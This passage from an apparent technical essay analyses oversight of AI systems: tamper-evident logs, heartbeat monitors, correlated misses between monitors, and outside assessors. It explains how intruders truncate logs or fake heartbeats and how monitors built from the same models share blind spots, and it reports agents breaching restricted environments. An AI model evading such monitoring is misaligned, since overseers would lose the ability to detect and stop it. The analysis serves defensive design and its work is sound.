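Forward-secure tags don't protect the end of the log. The intruder can delete records 801 to 1,000 and leave 800 records with valid tags. The intruder can't write a new record 801, because that record's key is gone, but the shortened log looks like one from a server that crashed or had nothing more to record. Yavuz and colleagues therefore require a log to be append-only as well as forward-secure, so that an intruder can't selectively delete earlier records either.

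One solution is to combine the tags into a single running value:

Aᵢ = H(Aᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ)

The server keeps only the latest value and erases the previous one, along with the individual tags. An intruder who cuts the log back to record 800 would need A₈₀₀, which the server has erased. But a disk fault in one record makes the check fail for the whole log, without showing which record is damaged. An intruder who found an old backup could also restore the shorter log together with its matching value.

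The server can prevent that too by regularly sending the number of records to an outside computer. If the last number it sent was 990, a log that ends at record 800 is incomplete. The intruder can still delete records added after the last count without contradicting it, so the server has to send the count often.

### When silence is the alarm

An intruder who controls the server can discard its alarms, but a heartbeat makes that harder to hide. The server sends a signed message at regular intervals, and an outside monitor raises an alarm if one doesn't arrive. Each message is a response to a fresh random number from the monitor, as in attestation. If the message includes the log's record count and running value, the monitor can also detect when someone shortens the log.

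The monitor has to allow for ordinary network trouble. Suppose the server sends a message every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm for every missing message would go off about 86 times a day. If the monitor waits for three missing messages in a row, random losses cause an alarm only about once every four months, but an intruder who stops the heartbeat has up to 30 seconds before the alarm goes off.

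Waiting 30 seconds doesn't filter out most real outages, which usually last longer. If each of 1,000 servers loses its connection for a few minutes twice a year, the operator gets more than five alarms a day that look like an attack. And if the developer automatically withdraws the key to the weights whenever the heartbeat stops, anyone who can interrupt the network can shut down the service.

A heartbeat can also continue after the server has been compromised. Someone who has copied the signing key can send the messages from another computer while the owner opens the case. An intruder may also leave the heartbeat program running and change only the misuse classifier. The signal shows little more than that somebody with the key is still answering. The developer can learn more by combining the heartbeat with the test conversations described earlier.

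Even when a monitor works, the response to its alarm can be slow. A person began reviewing OpenAI's September alert three minutes after it arrived, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* reports that the automatic stop didn't work as intended, and the training run continued until a staff member ended it about two and a half hours after the first detection.

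In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Diario TI reports that the company is now working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The activity would then stop even if nobody responded, but every false alarm that nobody handled in time would interrupt legitimate work. False alarms already constrain OpenAI, which lets only alerts from its frontier training wake staff at any hour and restricts most others to working hours.

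### Two monitors that miss the same thing

A second monitor helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of misuse, and either can raise the alarm alone. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in training data that both use. That cause alone lets 2% of misuse past both. Each monitor misses another 8% for its own reasons, and these separate misses coincide about 0.64% of the time. If m is each monitor's miss rate and s the share of misses with a common cause, then approximately:

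P(both miss) ≈ s × m + ((1 − s) × m)²

The pair therefore misses about 2.6%, and the common cause accounts for roughly three quarters of that. The next table adds a third monitor affected by the same cause.

| Share of each monitor's misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two monitors | Missed by all of three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| One fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
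| One half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Reducing the monitors' shared weakness from a fifth to a tenth helps more than adding a third monitor with the same weakness. Either change increases both detection and false alarms, as does letting any one tamper sensor trigger the response.

The benefit disappears if the monitors work in sequence and the second examines only what the first has flagged. Two stages that each independently miss 10% of cases then miss 19% in total. OpenAI's first two layers work mainly this way, with activation probes choosing what a language model reviews. The company also sends the language model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. This recovers at most one in twenty of the cases the probes miss, so its main value is showing the company what kinds of misconduct the probes overlook.

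The 10% miss rate is less stable than the calculation suggests. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Suppose two monitors each miss 0.2% of one kind of attack and 23% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. Each monitor would miss 11.6% of attacks on average, and multiplying the averages would predict that 1.3% of attacks would get past both. The actual figure would be 2.6%, even if the monitors' misses were independent within each kind of attack.

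Two monitors can therefore fail together without sharing a component, because some attacks are hard for both. The operator should run them on the same attacks and count the joint misses instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. This takes a fairly large test. Joint miss rates of 1% and 2.6% would produce about 10 and 26 misses among 1,000 attacks, but only about 1 and 3 among 100, a difference that could easily be chance. AISI adds that showing whether synthetic attacks resemble real misconduct is an unsolved problem.

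Monitors built from language models may share weights with the agents they watch. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents used inside the companies. A weakness from training could then affect both the agent and its monitor, even though they run on different machines under different administrators.

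A company has good reason to use its own models as monitors, because they may be the most capable ones available. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol, and it didn't publish the detection rates.

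The most accurate monitor available may not be the best one to add as a second. If two monitors from the same family each miss 10%, and half of each one's misses come from a shared weakness while the rest are independent, the pair misses about 5.3%. Replacing the second with an unrelated monitor that misses 25% would lower that to 2.5%, if its misses were independent of the first's. A weaker model from another company, or a sensor that measures something quite different, such as a GPU's current, may therefore add more protection than a second copy of the strongest model.

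### Who watches the monitor?

An adversary can also corrupt an outside monitor. The operator could add a second monitor to check the first and a third to check the second, but eventually has to trust the last check. That check might be a component small enough to verify, a group of parties with opposed interests who must agree, or a physical inspection.

| Where the checking stops | What the operator still has to trust | Main costs |
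|---|---|---|
| Small component | The verification, and that the installed device matches the design | It enforces only simple rules, and a flaw affects every copy |
| Opposed parties | That they don't collude and aren't all deceived in the same way | Delay, vetoes, and confidential data in more hands |
| Physical inspection | The inspectors and their instruments | Slow visits, gaps between visits, and exposure of the site's secrets |

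The reference monitor approach relies on a small component, and the separate tamper circuit in FlexHEG follows the same principle. A device that only counts log records or checks network addresses needs no supervisor to judge its decisions, because people can work out beforehand what it will do in every case, which they can't do for a monitor based on a language model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. An operator can use a language model as a monitor, but has little reason to leave it unchecked.

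A small component attracts attackers because so much depends on it. If 1,000 servers use the same device, its designers have to find every serious flaw before an attacker finds one.

Opposed parties don't need to trust each other. Suppose the developer, the data centre's owner and an inspector must sign a statement that the server is in order. Each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to sign a false statement, and a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day. The result depends on how many signatures the rule requires:

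| Signatures required | Chance that enough parties would sign a false statement | Chance that too few are available to sign a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the strongest evidence but lets any one party block the service. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise for a server that customers use every day, though a treaty might need all three.

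These figures assume that the parties have opposing interests on the question being checked. The developer and the data centre's owner may disagree about who should have the weights, but both could benefit from hiding a forbidden training run from the inspector. Their two signatures would then provide little more assurance than one, and only the inspector's would add much.

OpenAI has begun to let outside parties check its monitoring. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the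 terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI therefore keeps some control over the evidence about itself. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how a removal limits its conclusions, so readers will know about at least some of the gaps. This is much better than leaving the gaps unmarked, though readers still have to take some conclusions on trust.

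A physical inspection lets a person check the machine without relying on its software. The inspector can look for added equipment, compare a circuit with its published design, or attach a separate instrument. But the inspector has to trust the instrument's supplier, and the earlier studies of seals show that signs of tampering can be easy to hide. There are also long gaps between visits. If an inspector comes every 90 days and has a 95% chance of recognising a change at each visit, an alteration made at a random time goes undiscovered for about 50 days on average. If the chance is only 50%, the average rises to about 135 days. Either delay is far too long to stop a thief from copying the weights, but may be short enough to interrupt a long, forbidden training run.

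### Costs to the operator and its users

Outside monitoring can use a lot of computation. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run models) for the traffic it monitored, though this varied widely between kinds of work. A second monitor of the same kind would bring this to about 40%, which gives the operator a strong incentive to choose a second monitor that uses less compute or to leave some traffic unmonitored.

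An outside monitor with access to detailed information also gives thieves another place to steal it from. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in OpenAI's standard internal coding deployments, the monitor receives the full conversation, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the results of its tool calls. If the server and the monitor each have an independent 2% chance of a breach that exposes the conversations in a year, the chance of at least one such breach is about 4%. The developer can reduce this risk by deleting records sooner, but investigators then have less evidence if an intrusion goes unnoticed for months.

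When OpenAI monitors its own staff's conversations, it shows people only the interactions that appear problematic, so most of the conversations have no human reader. According to Diario TI, the version for outside customers doesn't routinely send cases to human reviewers at OpenAI, but it can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive the alerts themselves. This is a sensible way to protect confidential work from OpenAI's staff, but a poor safeguard when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert may then go to the person it is about. The company also honours agreements to retain none of a customer's data, which can leave the monitor with less context for judging a long series of actions.
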